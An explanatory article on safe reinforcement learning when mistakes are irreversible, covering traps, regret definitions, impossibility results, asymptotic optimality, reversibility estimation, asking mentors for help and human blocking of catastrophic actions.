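# Safe learning when mistakes cannot be undone

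## Why irreversible mistakes change the learning problem

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to act by trying actions and observing the rewards that follow. Most of its theory assumes that an agent can recover from a bad action and do better later. That assumption can fail in surgery, driving or power grid control. Research on safe learning under irreversibility studies how an agent can still learn in such settings.

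In this literature, a catastrophe is an error that later good behaviour cannot repair. It need not be large, so a severed nerve counts as well as a wrecked power station. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car, which cannot make up for a crash by driving very well afterwards.

### Learning by trial

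At each moment, a surgical robot removing a tumour is in some state, which includes the position of its instruments, the camera image and the patient's blood pressure. It picks an action, such as advancing the blade by a millimetre or stopping to seal a vessel. It then receives a reward, which is a number such as +1 for each cubic millimetre of tumour removed, and the operation moves on to a new state. A policy is a rule that says which action to take in each state. Learning means changing the policy based on the rewards.

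A Markov decision process (MDP) describes this mathematically. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function r(s, a), and transition probabilities p(s′ | s, a), the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, so the state must include anything from the past that still matters. For example, if an earlier nick in an artery makes bleeding more likely, the state must include the nick. The agent usually doesn't know p or r at the start.

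An agent generally has to try an action to learn its effects. The simplest methods for this exploration rely on chance. Under ε-greedy, the agent usually takes the action that looks best but, with a small probability ε, picks one at random. García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that most exploration methods don't account for risk. Suppose ε is 1% and the robot always has ten actions available, one of which cuts an artery. It will cut the artery about once in 1,000 steps, even long after it has learned how harmful this is.

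Researchers can tolerate an agent's mistakes because they can usually reset the task. They divide it into episodes, which are attempts with a definite end, such as a game of chess or a single simulated operation. After each episode the agent returns to its starting state, and its earlier mistakes no longer count. A hospital cannot return a patient to the same starting state for another attempt, as a simulator can.

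### Environments with and without a way back

Resets are one way to make mistakes recoverable. The other is an environment in which the agent can find its own way back. An MDP is communicating if, for any two states, some policy leads from the one to the other with positive probability. *Transfer in Reinforcement Learning via Regret Bounds for Learning Agents* (2022) adopts this condition so that an agent can always recover from a single wrong action, and measures how long recovery may take by the diameter:

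D = max over pairs s, s′ of (min over policies π of T_π(s, s′))

Here T_π(s, s′) is the expected number of steps to get from s to s′ under policy π. The diameter is the expected length of the longest trip between any two states, for an agent that uses the fastest policy for each trip.

Guarantees on an agent's regret can depend on the MDP's diameter, D, which is the expected number of steps the fastest policy needs to travel between the two states that are hardest to connect. Regret here is the reward the agent loses compared with the best policy for the MDP. *REGAL* (2012) gives a bound for an algorithm by Auer and colleagues, whose regret in communicating MDPs after T steps is at most about D·S·√(A·T), leaving out logarithmic factors, where S and A are the numbers of states and actions. Since √T grows more slowly than T, this regret is sublinear, which means that the average loss per step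 falls to zero. But the bound also grows in proportion to D. If the robot can drift into a state that it escapes only once in 10,000 tries, D is at least 10,000, and the bound takes correspondingly longer to become informative. If the robot can never escape, D is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing. In practice, then, a mistake that is very hard to undo differs less from one that is impossible to undo than the definitions suggest.

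Yu and Heidt (2026), in *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs*, describe classes broader than communicating MDPs. A weakly communicating MDP is a communicating one plus, possibly, some states that the agent eventually leaves for good whatever it does. Mistakes there can still be undone. In a multichain MDP, the agent may settle in one of several regions, some better than others, with no path between them. For example, a robot that goes down a steep slope may be unable to climb back. The best achievable long-run average reward then depends on where the agent is, whereas in a communicating MDP it is the same everywhere. In the classification that *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs* (2026) follows, "multichain" is the most general class and includes all the others, so some multichain MDPs are weakly communicating. Irreversible mistakes arise in those that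 are not, which can contain traps, states that permanently lower the reward an agent can still obtain.

Traps also make a claim of low regret hard to interpret without knowing how regret is defined. Imagine that the robot severs a nerve at its first step and earns nothing from then on, while a surgeon in its place would have earned 1 at every later step. One definition compares the two on the robot's own sequence of states. Nobody could earn anything in those states after the cut, so the robot's regret stops growing, and by this measure it is doing as well as possible. Another definition lets each follow its own sequence of states from the same start, which gives a regret of T − 1 over T steps. Plaut and colleagues use separate sequences and compare the agent with a mentor, a person or trusted policy that shows an action when the agent asks.

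### Why averages mislead

Sublinear regret permits any number of mistakes as long as they become rare. Whether rare is good enough depends on how the losses combine.

The ε-greedy robot above has a 0.1% chance of catastrophe at each step. Its chance of surviving 1,000 steps is therefore 0.999^1000, or about 37%, and its chance of surviving 5,000 is below 1%. To have a 99% chance of surviving 1,000 steps, it would need to reduce the risk per step to about 0.001%.

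Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, build their theory on this product. They define the payoff at each step as the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened so far. The product of the payoffs is then the probability of avoiding catastrophe altogether. The steps need not be independent, since each probability is already conditional on survival up to that point. Standard theory adds the payoffs instead, which would give the robot a near-perfect total of 999 out of a possible 1,000 even though it probably does not survive.

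An agent that drives the sum of its risks at each step to zero is safe, because the chance of at least one catastrophe can never exceed that sum. The danger comes from tolerating a total that keeps growing, not from using sums. Suppose a designer knows the horizon T in advance and makes the robot more careful for longer runs. If the risk per step is 1/√T, the average risk goes to zero as T grows, but so does the chance of survival. At T = 10,000, the robot faces a 1% risk 10,000 times. If the risk per step is 1/T, the chance of survival is about 37% for any long run. Survival approaches certainty only when the risk per step shrinks faster than 1/T. Plaut, Zhu and Russell therefore ask for subconstant regret, meaning that the total shortfall, and not just the average, must vanish as the horizon grows. They prove the same kind of bound for the sum of payoffs as for the product.

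*Ergodicity in reinforcement learning*, a tutorial by Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026), describes the problem more generally by distinguishing two ways to average rewards. The ensemble average is taken over many copies of an agent at one moment, and the time average is taken over the long life of one copy. A reward process is ergodic when the two are equal. Reinforcement learning normally maximizes an expected value, which is an ensemble average, but the owner of a single robot that nobody can reset cares about the time average.

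One example is a delivery robot that earns 100 points per delivery and loses 1 point per time step. A direct route takes 10 steps but passes through a crowd, where there is a 1% chance per trip that someone destroys the robot. A safe route takes 20 steps. The direct route has the higher expected score per trip, about 89 points compared with 80, but if the robot keeps taking it, it will almost surely be destroyed eventually.

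The mistake in this example was to assume a reset by scoring each trip as though it began with an intact robot, not to use expected values. If we add up the expected reward over a fixed number of trips and count a destroyed robot as earning nothing, the safe route has the higher total from the twenty-third trip onward.

The tutorial's other example is harder to dismiss. In each round, a fair coin toss multiplies a gambler's wealth by either 1.5 or 0.6. The mean factor is 1.05, so expected wealth grows by 5% a round. But a typical run has about as many heads as tails, and one of each multiplies wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, or about 0.95 per round. After 100 rounds, a stake of 100 has an expected value of about 13,000 and a typical value of about 0.5. A few extremely lucky runs account for the high mean. In Baumann and colleagues' simulation, all ten gamblers end with almost nothing. They also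 report that proximal policy optimization, a widely used training algorithm, learned to stake less than everything and still lost money. Lengthening the horizon does not help here, and neither does maximizing the long-run average reward, because that criterion still takes an expectation first.

A gambler who stakes only a quarter of their wealth each round multiplies it by 1.125 or 0.9, so typical wealth grows by about 0.6% a round. Expected utility theory found this answer long ago, since anyone who maximizes the expected logarithm of wealth chooses this stake. Peters and Gell-Mann note in *Evaluating gambles using dynamics* (2014) that logarithmic utility is mathematically equivalent to their growth-rate criterion when gains and losses multiply. Their disagreement with expected utility theory is over whether the logarithm describes a person's psychology or the dynamics of the gamble. A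 designer can leave that question open and still apply the practical lesson, which is to check what is being averaged before trusting the average. A catastrophe is the extreme case of the coin toss, in which a loss multiplies wealth by zero and no later gain can restore it.

### The limits of simulation

It helps a great deal to let the agent make its mistakes in a simulator and deploy it only once it has learned. A surgical robot can damage a simulated artery without hurting anyone, and it can learn the common ways for an operation to go wrong before it touches a patient.

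Training in simulation can also produce the wrong behavior. If every simulated trip is a separate episode with a new robot, the delivery robot will learn to take the direct route, because that route earns more per trip. The designer has to make the episodes long enough, or the penalty for destruction large enough, for training to reflect real use, where a destroyed robot cannot be reset.

The deeper difficulty is that training may not cover the situations an agent meets in deployment. Plaut and colleagues argue that sufficiently general agents will inevitably meet such unfamiliar situations, and that learned models often behave unpredictably in them. For example, a surgical robot may encounter scar tissue from an unrecorded operation or an artery in an unusual place. Baumann and colleagues mention the related "big world hypothesis", which holds that the world is too complex for the agent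 to model, so even an environment with fixed rules appears to the agent to keep changing.

The strength of this argument depends on how general the robot's work is. For a robot arm that repeats one motion in a fenced cell, a good simulator may cover nearly everything that can happen. It cannot do so for a surgical robot that must operate on any patient who arrives, and testing in simulation does not make up for what the simulator misses. A robot with a catastrophe rate of one in 1,000 operations still has about a 5% chance of completing 3,000 simulated operations without a catastrophe. Even that figure assumes that the simulated patients resemble real ones, which is the assumption in doubt.

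### Where else knowledge can come from

In deployment, the agent will face actions it has never tried and cannot safely test. Such an action may lead to lasting reward or lasting harm, and the agent cannot tell which from its own trials alone, so it needs outside knowledge. In their survey, García and Fernández sorted this knowledge into initial knowledge, demonstrations and teacher advice. A slightly finer division is useful because the sources supply different things and fail in different ways.

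Prior knowledge is what designers build in before the robot starts, such as a limit on force, a list of forbidden actions, or a policy they trust to be safe. It protects from the first step, but only against dangers the designers foresaw. Observation means learning from what happened to others, for instance from hospital records that include outcomes. The robot can study any disasters in these records without causing one, but the records cover only what people did and wrote down.

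A demonstration is a record of someone doing the task, which the agent copies or interprets. A surgeon's demonstration does not show what would have happened if the surgeon had cut two millimetres to the left, and a good surgeon's demonstrations may contain no near-disasters from which the agent could learn to recover. García and Fernández describe a case where examples of competent behaviour helped. The winner of the helicopter control task in a 2009 reinforcement learning competition started its search from neural networks that imitated error-free teachers.

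Unlike a demonstration, advice concerns the situation the robot faces now. The robot can ask a mentor for advice, which works only if it notices that it needs help, or the mentor can offer it unprompted, which requires someone to be watching.

The last source is inference about what people value. If a surgeon slows down near the facial nerve, a robot could infer that protecting the nerve matters and apply this to an operation that nobody has demonstrated. The inference could also be wrong, since the surgeon may only have been tired.

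"Value" has a second, technical meaning in reinforcement learning. A value estimate predicts the future reward that an agent will collect from a given state, whereas a person's values are what that person cares about. The two can differ completely. A robot whose reward counts only the tumour tissue it removes may give a high value estimate to a plan that severs the facial nerve on the way to the tumour, and that estimate may be perfectly accurate as a prediction of reward. The patient, who can no longer smile, would call the result a catastrophe. More data would improve the estimate but would not solve this problem, because the fault lies in the reward. The definition of a trap has the same weakness. It refers to the reward that an agent can still obtain, so if the reward function ignores the nerve, the definition does not count severing it as irreversible.

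## What no learner can guarantee on its own

No learning algorithm can guarantee that an agent with no outside knowledge will avoid traps. The proof uses only two environments and a single decision.

### The Heaven or Hell problem

An agent starts in a state with two possible actions. One leads to Heaven, where it earns a reward of 1 at every step, and the other leads to Hell, where it earns 0. The agent can never leave Heaven or Hell. In environment A, action 1 leads to Heaven and action 2 to Hell. In environment B, the actions are swapped. The agent knows all of this except which environment it is in.

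Regret here is the reward that the agent loses compared with the best policy for its environment, when each follows its own sequence of states from the start. After T steps it comes to:

| | Environment A | Environment B |
|---|---|---|
| The agent takes action 1 | 0 | T |
| The agent takes action 2 | T | 0 |

Whichever action the agent takes, there is an environment in which it loses everything. Choosing at random doesn't help much. If the agent takes action 1 with probability p, its expected regret is (1 − p)T in environment A and pT in environment B. These add up to T, so at least one is T/2 or more. *Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning Without Episodes* (Osband and Van Roy, 2016) gives the average-case version of this result, that no algorithm can have an expected regret below T/2 if the two environments are equally likely.

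Marcus Hutter described an early version of the problem in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000), and Plaut and colleagues call it the "Heaven or Hell" problem. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, gives a variant that looks more like ordinary work. The agent earns a reward of 1 at every step while it keeps taking action a, but taking action b once traps it permanently. In a second environment, the effects of a and b are swapped. An agent that takes a from the start does perfectly in the first environment but is trapped in the second.

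The loss in the Heaven or Hell problem is so large because the only observation that could tell the two environments apart comes after the irreversible step. More computing power or better statistics would not change that. Ignorance alone does not explain the loss. If a slot machine has one arm that always pays 1 and another that always pays 0, an agent that doesn't know which is which is just as ignorant as the agent in Heaven or Hell, yet it loses at most one reward in finding out.

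Jan Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), calls a class of environments learnable if some algorithm guarantees sublinear regret in all of them. No class that contains both environments is learnable, and any very general class, such as all finite MDPs, contains both. A surgical robot will rarely face such perfect symmetry, since there is usually some reason to think one action is more dangerous than the other. But that reason must come from something other than the robot trying the two actions itself.

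### Definitions of regret that hide the failure

Some published guarantees of low regret seem to contradict this result, often because they define regret using only the agent's own sequence of states.

Kosoy describes how this happens when researchers divide one unbroken run into episodes without resetting anything. In each episode, they compare what the agent earns with what the best policy would have earned from the state in which the agent's earlier behaviour left it. Suppose a run of 1,000 steps consists of 100 such episodes, and the agent enters Hell at the first step. Its regret is 10 in the first episode and zero in the other 99, so its total regret is 10, although it has earned 1,000 less than the best policy would have from the start.

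This kind of definition works when the agent's actions don't affect which situations come next, as in weather forecasting. When there are traps, the wrong algorithms score well under it. Kosoy points out that algorithms designed for sublinear regret in this sense, over sufficiently general classes of environments, keep exploring at random and so eventually enter every trap they encounter.

### Asymptotic optimality

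The impossibility result rules out a guarantee that an agent will do as well as was possible from the start. A weaker target is asymptotic optimality, which requires only that the agent eventually do as well as is possible from wherever it has ended up. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) shows that even this target is dangerous.

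Let h_t be everything the agent has done and observed before step t. The value V^π(h_t) is the future reward that policy π can expect after that history, with nearer rewards counting for more and the total scaled to lie between 0 and 1. V*(h_t) is the highest value that any policy could have after the same history. A policy is strongly asymptotically optimal if, with probability 1,

V*(h_t) − V^π(h_t) → 0 as t → ∞

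An agent is weakly asymptotically optimal if, with probability 1, the average of this gap over the first t steps goes to 0 as t grows. Such an agent can keep making serious mistakes forever, as long as the fraction of time it spends on them goes to 0.

Both definitions require the agent to succeed in every computable environment, meaning every environment whose probabilities a program could calculate to any precision. This class is much wider than finite MDPs. It includes environments that never repeat a state and ones whose rules change after a million steps.

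Because V* is calculated from the agent's own history, an agent in Hell meets both standards. For this reason, Cohen and colleagues describe asymptotic optimality as a much weaker requirement than sublinear regret, although sublinear regret does not imply strong asymptotic optimality. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of an agent at a two-armed slot machine that pulls the bad arm at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. Its regret grows only logarithmically, but the gap between its value and V* does not converge to zero.

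Researchers have designed agents that meet these standards in theory. One, BayesExp, is weakly asymptotically optimal. It explores whenever the amount it expects to learn exceeds a threshold that falls over time. Another, Inq, is strongly asymptotically optimal for suitable ways of discounting future reward. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) listed the strong version as impossible, but the theorem it relied on covers only deterministic policies, and Inq decides at random when to explore.

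### Why such an agent tries everything

Cohen and colleagues make one assumption, called No Heaven, about the true environment: no course of action has a value that approaches 1. The agent may still earn the maximum reward infinitely often, but it cannot eventually expect nearly the maximum over almost all of its planning horizon.

The Try Everything lemma applies to any routine that a program could specify, any recognizable kind of situation that keeps coming up, and any number of steps m. With probability 1, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will follow that routine for m steps from that kind of situation infinitely many times. The same holds for a weakly asymptotically optimal agent if the situation comes up in a positive share of all steps.

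A robot that passes a red button every day might press it three times, see nothing good happen, and never press it again. A second environment could be identical to the true one until the fourth press, then pay a reward of 1 forever. The robot's experience fits both environments equally well, so it behaves the same way in both. In the second environment, the best policy at the button is to press it, which has a value of 1. The robot walks past, and by the No Heaven assumption its own value stays below 1. The gap never closes, so the robot is not asymptotically optimal there. But the second environment is computable, so an asymptotically optimal agent has to do well in it too. It must therefore press the button a fourth time, and the same argument applies to the fifth press and every later one. An induction extends the proof to routines that take several steps.

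The argument depends on this assumption because a robot that already earned nearly 1 at every step would have almost nothing to gain from the button. Cohen and colleagues note, however, that existing asymptotically optimal agents try everything even without the assumption.

One of the three authors had a similar worry as a child. He wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, and it bothered him that he might be missing an enormous opportunity by never testing this. He did not jump, and he understood even then, without knowing the term, that he could never be asymptotically optimal.

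### Destroyed or incapacitated

The main theorem follows from the lemma. Cohen and colleagues call an event accessible infinitely often if a recognizable situation keeps recurring in which a fixed routine of k steps would cause the event with at least some fixed probability ε. By the lemma, the agent carries out this routine infinitely many times. The chance that the event has not happened after n separate attempts is at most (1 − ε)^n. If ε is 1%, this bound is about 37% after 100 attempts and about 0.004% after 1,000. With probability 1, then, every event either happens or becomes inaccessible. The result is slightly weaker for weakly optimal agents, since the event may remain accessible in situations that make up a vanishing share of the agent's life.

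The paper's title refers to one event, the agent's own destruction. The agent is "destroyed" if this event happens and "incapacitated" if the event becomes inaccessible. Cohen and colleagues deliberately leave "destroyed" open. It could mean that all future rewards are 0, or that the agent's actions no longer affect its observations or rewards. The theorem holds for either meaning.

The term "incapacitated" is more debatable. The paper acknowledges that a chess program cannot destroy itself and that nobody would call it incapacitated. But it argues that a person or an advanced agent in the real world has so many ways to destroy itself that losing all of them would mean a drastic loss of ability. As an example, it says that mental hospitals regard even a pen as giving a patient the means. The argument is convincing for most machines that move around, since a robot that can use stairs can also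 throw itself down them. However, the label would also apply to a robot whose owners had made its workplace completely safe, and that robot might do its job very well.

The theorem covers more than self-destruction. For example, an asymptotically optimal surgical robot will eventually sever a patient's facial nerve unless it permanently loses the opportunity. But the theorem describes the limit of an infinite life, and an agent could work for centuries before trying the fatal routine. The theorem is therefore a reason not to adopt asymptotic optimality as a goal, but it does not give the risk of running a particular agent for a year.

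### A Bayesian agent that stops exploring

Some agents do stop exploring. A Bayesian agent starts with a probability for each possible model of the world, updates these probabilities as it gets evidence, and takes the action with the highest expected value. The best-known theoretical example is Hutter's AIXI, which considers every computable environment. Cohen and colleagues illustrate its behaviour with a much smaller set of models.

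At each step, the agent can take action 0, which always gives a reward of 1/2, or action 1, which may give more. In model i, action 1 gives a reward of 0 before step i and 1 from step i onward. In one further model, action 1 always gives 0. The agent initially assigns this last model a probability of 1/2 and model i a probability of 1/(2(i+1)(i+2)), so model 0 gets 1/4, model 1 gets 1/12 and so on. It discounts future reward by a factor of 0.9 per step.

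An agent that always takes action 0 has a value of 0.5. Suppose that it tries action 1 once, at step 0, and continues only if the action pays. With probability 1/4 it earns 1 forever, for a value of 1. Otherwise it loses one reward and then returns to action 0, for a value of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. The expected value is

0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.45 = 0.5875

This is higher than 0.5, so the agent should explore at the start.

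Now suppose that the agent tries action 1 at step 100 and earns nothing. This rules out models 0 to 100. The models that remain, apart from the one in which action 1 never pays, started with a combined probability of only 1/204. After updating, the agent gives a probability of 102/103 to the model in which action 1 never pays. Even if all the other models were about to pay immediately, another try would be worth at most

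(102/103) × 0.45 + (1/103) × 1 ≈ 0.455

This is less than 0.5, so the agent never tries action 1 again. By the same arithmetic, trying action 1 can be worthwhile only while the chance that it will ever yield a reward is above 1/11. A single failure at step 9 lowers that chance to 1/12, so the agent would give up much earlier than step 100.

If the agent stops and model 101 is the true one, action 1 starts to yield a reward at the very next step, and the agent earns 1/2 forever when it could have earned 1. Laurent Orseau proved that this can happen to any Bayes-optimal agent in a sufficiently general class of environments. He called it the "good enough effect", in which the agent decides that its present strategy is good enough and doesn't notice when something better becomes available.

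Cohen and colleagues consider it reasonable for an agent to stop exploring because continuing is so dangerous. But the agent's restraint comes entirely from its prior, the probabilities it starts with, and a bad prior can be disastrous. Leike and Hutter show how to construct a "dogmatic prior" for any computable policy. This prior gives most of the probability to a world that behaves normally as long as the agent follows the policy but sends it to Hell at the first deviation. The agent then follows the policy unless it expects almost no reward from it. Since it never deviates, it never sees evidence against its belief. It may do nothing forever if that is the chosen policy, and it will operate recklessly on patients if the policy says to.

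### Is the standard too strict?

A natural objection is that asymptotic optimality is an absurd standard, so its dangers show little about learning in general. No sensible surgeon tries every possible cut just because the next one might have a far better result. The red button argument relies on a world that behaves normally for three presses and turns into Heaven at the fourth, and a designer could reasonably ignore such worlds.

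Much of the literature makes the same criticism. Leike and Hutter doubt that even weak asymptotic optimality is a good criterion, because it requires BayesExp to take actions to which it assigns a high probability of being extremely harmful or dangerous. They also find the criterion too lenient, since an agent can meet it by walking into a trap. Leike's thesis credits the philosopher Toby Ord with this statement of the dilemma: "Either the agent gets caught in a trap or it is not asymptotically optimal."

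The objection is a good reason to reject asymptotic optimality as a goal, but it does not restore the guarantee that designers wanted. The Heaven or Hell problem has only three states and two actions, with no strange worlds or infinite exploration, yet no algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret on it. If a designer dismisses worlds in which the fourth press leads to Heaven, the agent no longer has to keep pressing the button, but that dismissal relies on outside knowledge about the world.

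Bayes-optimality is another possible standard. The forum post *Computational complexity of RL with traps* points out that it remains well defined when traps exist, whereas requiring regret to diminish is problematic, but Bayes-optimality can take a lot of computation. It also doesn't guarantee that an agent will avoid traps. In the Heaven or Hell problem with equal probabilities, both actions are Bayes-optimal, and either one gives the agent a 50% chance of ending up in Hell.

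### Four assumptions that restore guarantees

A designer can get a guarantee only by assuming something that rules out the Heaven or Hell problem or helps the agent solve it. Plaut and colleagues sort such assumptions into recoverable errors, prior knowledge and external help. They count a known safe policy as prior knowledge, but it should be treated separately because it protects the agent in a different way.

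The most common assumption is that the agent can recover from its errors. Osband and Van Roy explain that, without resets, algorithms with sublinear regret must assume some form of connection between states. The strictest form they list is an ergodic MDP, in which the agent can get from any state to any other whatever policy it follows. The thesis gives a more general condition. If an agent behaves as badly as possible until step t and then switches to the best policy, the value it has lost by then must shrink to zero as t grows. In such environments, an agent whose expected gap in value goes to zero also has sublinear regret compared with following the best policy from the start, provided its discounting meets some technical conditions.

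Whether an error counts as recoverable also depends on how far ahead the agent looks. Suppose a robot always needs 50 steps to climb out of a ditch. If its planning horizon keeps growing, those 50 steps matter less and less. If it discounts by a constant factor per step, as most algorithms do, its horizon stays the same and the 50 steps always matter just as much. By the thesis's definition, the error is then not recoverable, even though the robot always gets out.

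The second option is prior knowledge. In the Heaven or Hell problem, the agent only needs to know which action leads to Hell. Plaut and colleagues mention studies in which the agent knows from the start exactly which actions cause catastrophe. Kosoy argues that assuming prior knowledge is not very demanding in itself, because people already have the relevant knowledge for any task a person can do. The difficulty is conveying it to the algorithm. Someone must either write the knowledge down in mathematical form, which is hard when it is partly intuitive, or stay involved while the agent learns.

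A designer may instead give the agent a safe fallback, a policy known to be harmless but perhaps not very good. Suppose the Heaven or Hell problem had a third action that keeps the agent in the start state and gives a reward of 0.3. The agent could avoid Hell forever by always taking this action, but it would learn nothing about the other two, so its regret compared with the best policy would grow by 0.7 at every step. A fallback can keep an agent safe, but the agent needs another source of information to do better.

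Outside help can supply that information. If a mentor knows which action leads to Heaven, the learner needs to ask only once. In *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, a forum post about the paper with Catt and Hutter, Cohen writes, "exploration isn't safe. Don't do it", and recommends leaving it to a person or some other trusted entity. The paper's agent, Mentee, lets a mentor explore for it.

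Plaut and colleagues' 2024 paper left open whether an agent could earn high reward in a single unbroken run with traps while its regret and its number of queries to a mentor both grew sublinearly. Their 2025 paper gives an algorithm that does this under certain assumptions. One is local generalization, which means that the mentor's action in one situation is nearly as good in a similar one. They measure regret against the mentor, so an agent that follows its mentor into a trap has no regret.

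## Recognising actions that cannot be undone

An agent can take special care with irreversible actions only if it can recognise them before acting. *POLAR* (2026), a paper on preventing risky actions by software agents, gives the definition used in automated planning: an action is reversible if some sequence of further actions restores the state that came before it. When chance plays a part, a sequence may restore that state only some of the time. Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021), in *There Is No Turning Back*, therefore define a degree of reversibility:

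φ(s, a) = max over policies π of P_π(the agent returns to s after taking action a there)

An action is reversible if φ is 1 and irreversible if φ is 0. Turning a surgical robot's camera has a φ close to 1, because the robot can turn it back. Severing a nerve has a φ of 0, but so does removing a tumour, so not every irreversible action leads to a trap.

### Learning from the order of events

Calculating φ exactly takes a model of the environment and a search over policies. Grinsztajn and colleagues estimate it from recordings instead. If one situation always comes before another and never after it, there is probably no easy way back. Their method has four steps:

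1. Record trajectories, which are sequences of observations from an agent acting in the environment.
2. Pick two observations from the same trajectory, no more than a set number of steps apart, and shuffle them.
3. Train a neural network to estimate which of the two came first. Nobody has to label the data, because the recording contains the answer.
4. Treat a transition as irreversible if the network is confident about the order, beyond a threshold that the designer chooses.

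This works only after a transition has happened. To evaluate an action in advance, a second network learns to predict the first network's estimate from the current observation and the proposed action.

The resulting score is the estimated probability that the old state comes after the new one, in trajectories that contain both. If an agent shuttles between two states forever, each comes first about half the time, so the score is 0.5. If it never goes back to the old state, the score is 0. Grinsztajn and colleagues prove that the true score is always at least half the probability that the policy that produced the trajectories returns to the old state. A very low score therefore means that this policy rarely goes back.

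A classifier can flag an action as irreversible even though some policy could undo it. In Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes around a warehouse, one push against a wall takes at least 17 moves to undo, and an agent that moves at random will almost never find them. The paper has a second bound for such agents, but with four possible moves it guarantees only that the score for this push is above about 3 in 100 billion. No classifier is precise enough for a threshold that low. With the thresholds people use in practice, a flag means that the recorded agents rarely undid the action.

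The agent can use the score as a penalty or as a filter. The penalty subtracts reward for transitions that look irreversible but lets the agent make them if the gain is large enough. The filter rejects any action whose score is below the threshold and draws another from the policy.

With the penalty, an agent learned to balance a pole on a moving cart for the maximum of 200 steps without any reward for doing so. In Sokoban, adding the penalty to a standard learning algorithm produced an agent that consistently solved all 1,000 levels in the set. The filter did even better at balancing. In a version with a limit of 50,000 steps, an agent that chose its moves at random but used the filter kept the pole up seemingly indefinitely, while two conventional algorithms reached at most 1,152 and 2,801 steps. However, balancing is an unusually favourable task because it only requires the agent to stay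 in states it can recover from.

A task called Turf is more informative because the agent has to reach a goal. It crosses a small grid and permanently spoils any grass it steps on. With a threshold of 0.2, the filtered agent learned to reach the goal without spoiling any grass, although it learned more slowly than an unfiltered one. Above 0.4 it never reached the goal, and below 0.2 it spoiled grass. The right threshold depends on the environment. On a cliff where wind pushed the agent towards the edge 30% of the time, a random agent with a threshold of 0.2 survived about 20 steps out of 250, and one with a threshold of 0.4 survived all 250.

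Grinsztajn and colleagues suggest starting with a threshold of 0.5 and lowering it until the agent behaves as desired. This is trial and error, which a designer cannot rely on when mistakes are final. The clean record on Turf also excludes the trajectories used to train the filter, which came from a random agent that was free to walk on the grass.

### When order misleads

Grinsztajn and colleagues point out that if an agent always visits one place before another, the classifier will probably treat the trip as one-way, even if the agent could go back. For example, a hospital robot that always stops at the pharmacy before the ward could easily return to the pharmacy, but its recordings never show it doing so. To reduce this problem, they rely on the agent's policy changing as it learns and on training that encourages some randomness.

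The opposite error, rating an action as easy to undo when it is not, is more dangerous. Suppose a robot starts each attempt at the foot of a ladder and tries to climb to a shelf. It succeeds one time in ten and otherwise falls and breaks. Once on the shelf, it hardly ever steps down. The classifier compares the two places only in recordings that contain both, and in nearly all of these the foot of the ladder comes first. It will therefore rate stepping down from the shelf as easy to undo, although the robot has a 90% chance of breaking on the way back up. The theorem allows this error because it sets only a minimum for the score. A high score is therefore not evidence that an action is safe, though a low one is still a reason for caution.

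### Learning by getting stuck

People can tell an agent which states it cannot escape. *When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that learns from such labels and requests a reset from a person when it predicts that it is stuck. The paper calls a state irreversible if the agent cannot return from it to the region where it started. A typical example is a robot arm that has pushed an object off the table.

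Once the agent gets stuck, it stays stuck until the reset, so a person only has to find the step where it got stuck rather than label every state, which would take far too long. The program shows the person the middle state of the trajectory to label, then the middle state of whichever half contains the change, and so on. For a trajectory of 100,000 steps, about 17 labels are enough.

The labels train a classifier, and the agent requests a reset whenever the classifier gives its present state less than a 50% chance of being reversible. The agent also learns to assign a very low value to actions that lead to states labelled irreversible. Xie and colleagues tested this on four simulated tasks:

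| Task | How the agent gets stuck | Resets | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | It falls into a trench | Every 500 steps, by design | 3,260 |
| Tabletop | It drops a mug out of reach | 80 | 1,021 |
| Peg insertion | It drops the peg off the table | 124 | 2,083 |
| Running "cheetah" | It flips onto its back | About 750 | 8,748 |

In the maze, the comparison methods from safe reinforcement learning needed a label for each of 200,000 steps. On the tabletop and peg tasks, the agent needed far fewer resets than Leave No Trace, which requests a reset whenever the agent fails to return to its starting position. It also needed far fewer than the penalty method of Grinsztajn and colleagues, to which Xie and colleagues had added a rule for requesting resets. A third method, MEDAL, had no such rule and used only 10 resets, but it made no meaningful progress.

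Despite these savings, the method is unsuitable when a mistake would be catastrophic, because the agent asks for help after it has entered an irreversible state. Xie and colleagues expect that the agent will inevitably enter some of these states as it explores, and the classifier needs them as examples. In the maze, the agent moves at random once it predicts that it is stuck, which shows it more of the trench. It learned less efficiently when the researchers removed this step. Learning from such mistakes is reasonable when a person can reverse them, for example by putting the mug back. A surgical robot could not be trained this way, because it would have to sever dozens of nerves to produce the examples.

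### Blocking actions before they happen

A person who watches the agent can stop a dangerous action before it has any effect. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, tested this on three Atari games. They slowed each game down, and for the first 4.5 hours a person watched every frame. When the agent proposed a catastrophic action, the person substituted a safe one and the agent received a penalty. The researchers then trained a classifier, the Blocker, to imitate the person's decisions and take over for the rest of training. They set it to err towards blocking safe actions rather than allowing catastrophic ones.

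Atari games contain no real catastrophes, so the researchers chose one for each game: moving the paddle too near the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting one's own barriers in Space Invaders, and dying on the first level in Road Runner. In Pong and Space Invaders, the agents learned to play well without causing any catastrophes. In Road Runner, the death rate fell 50-fold, from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame.

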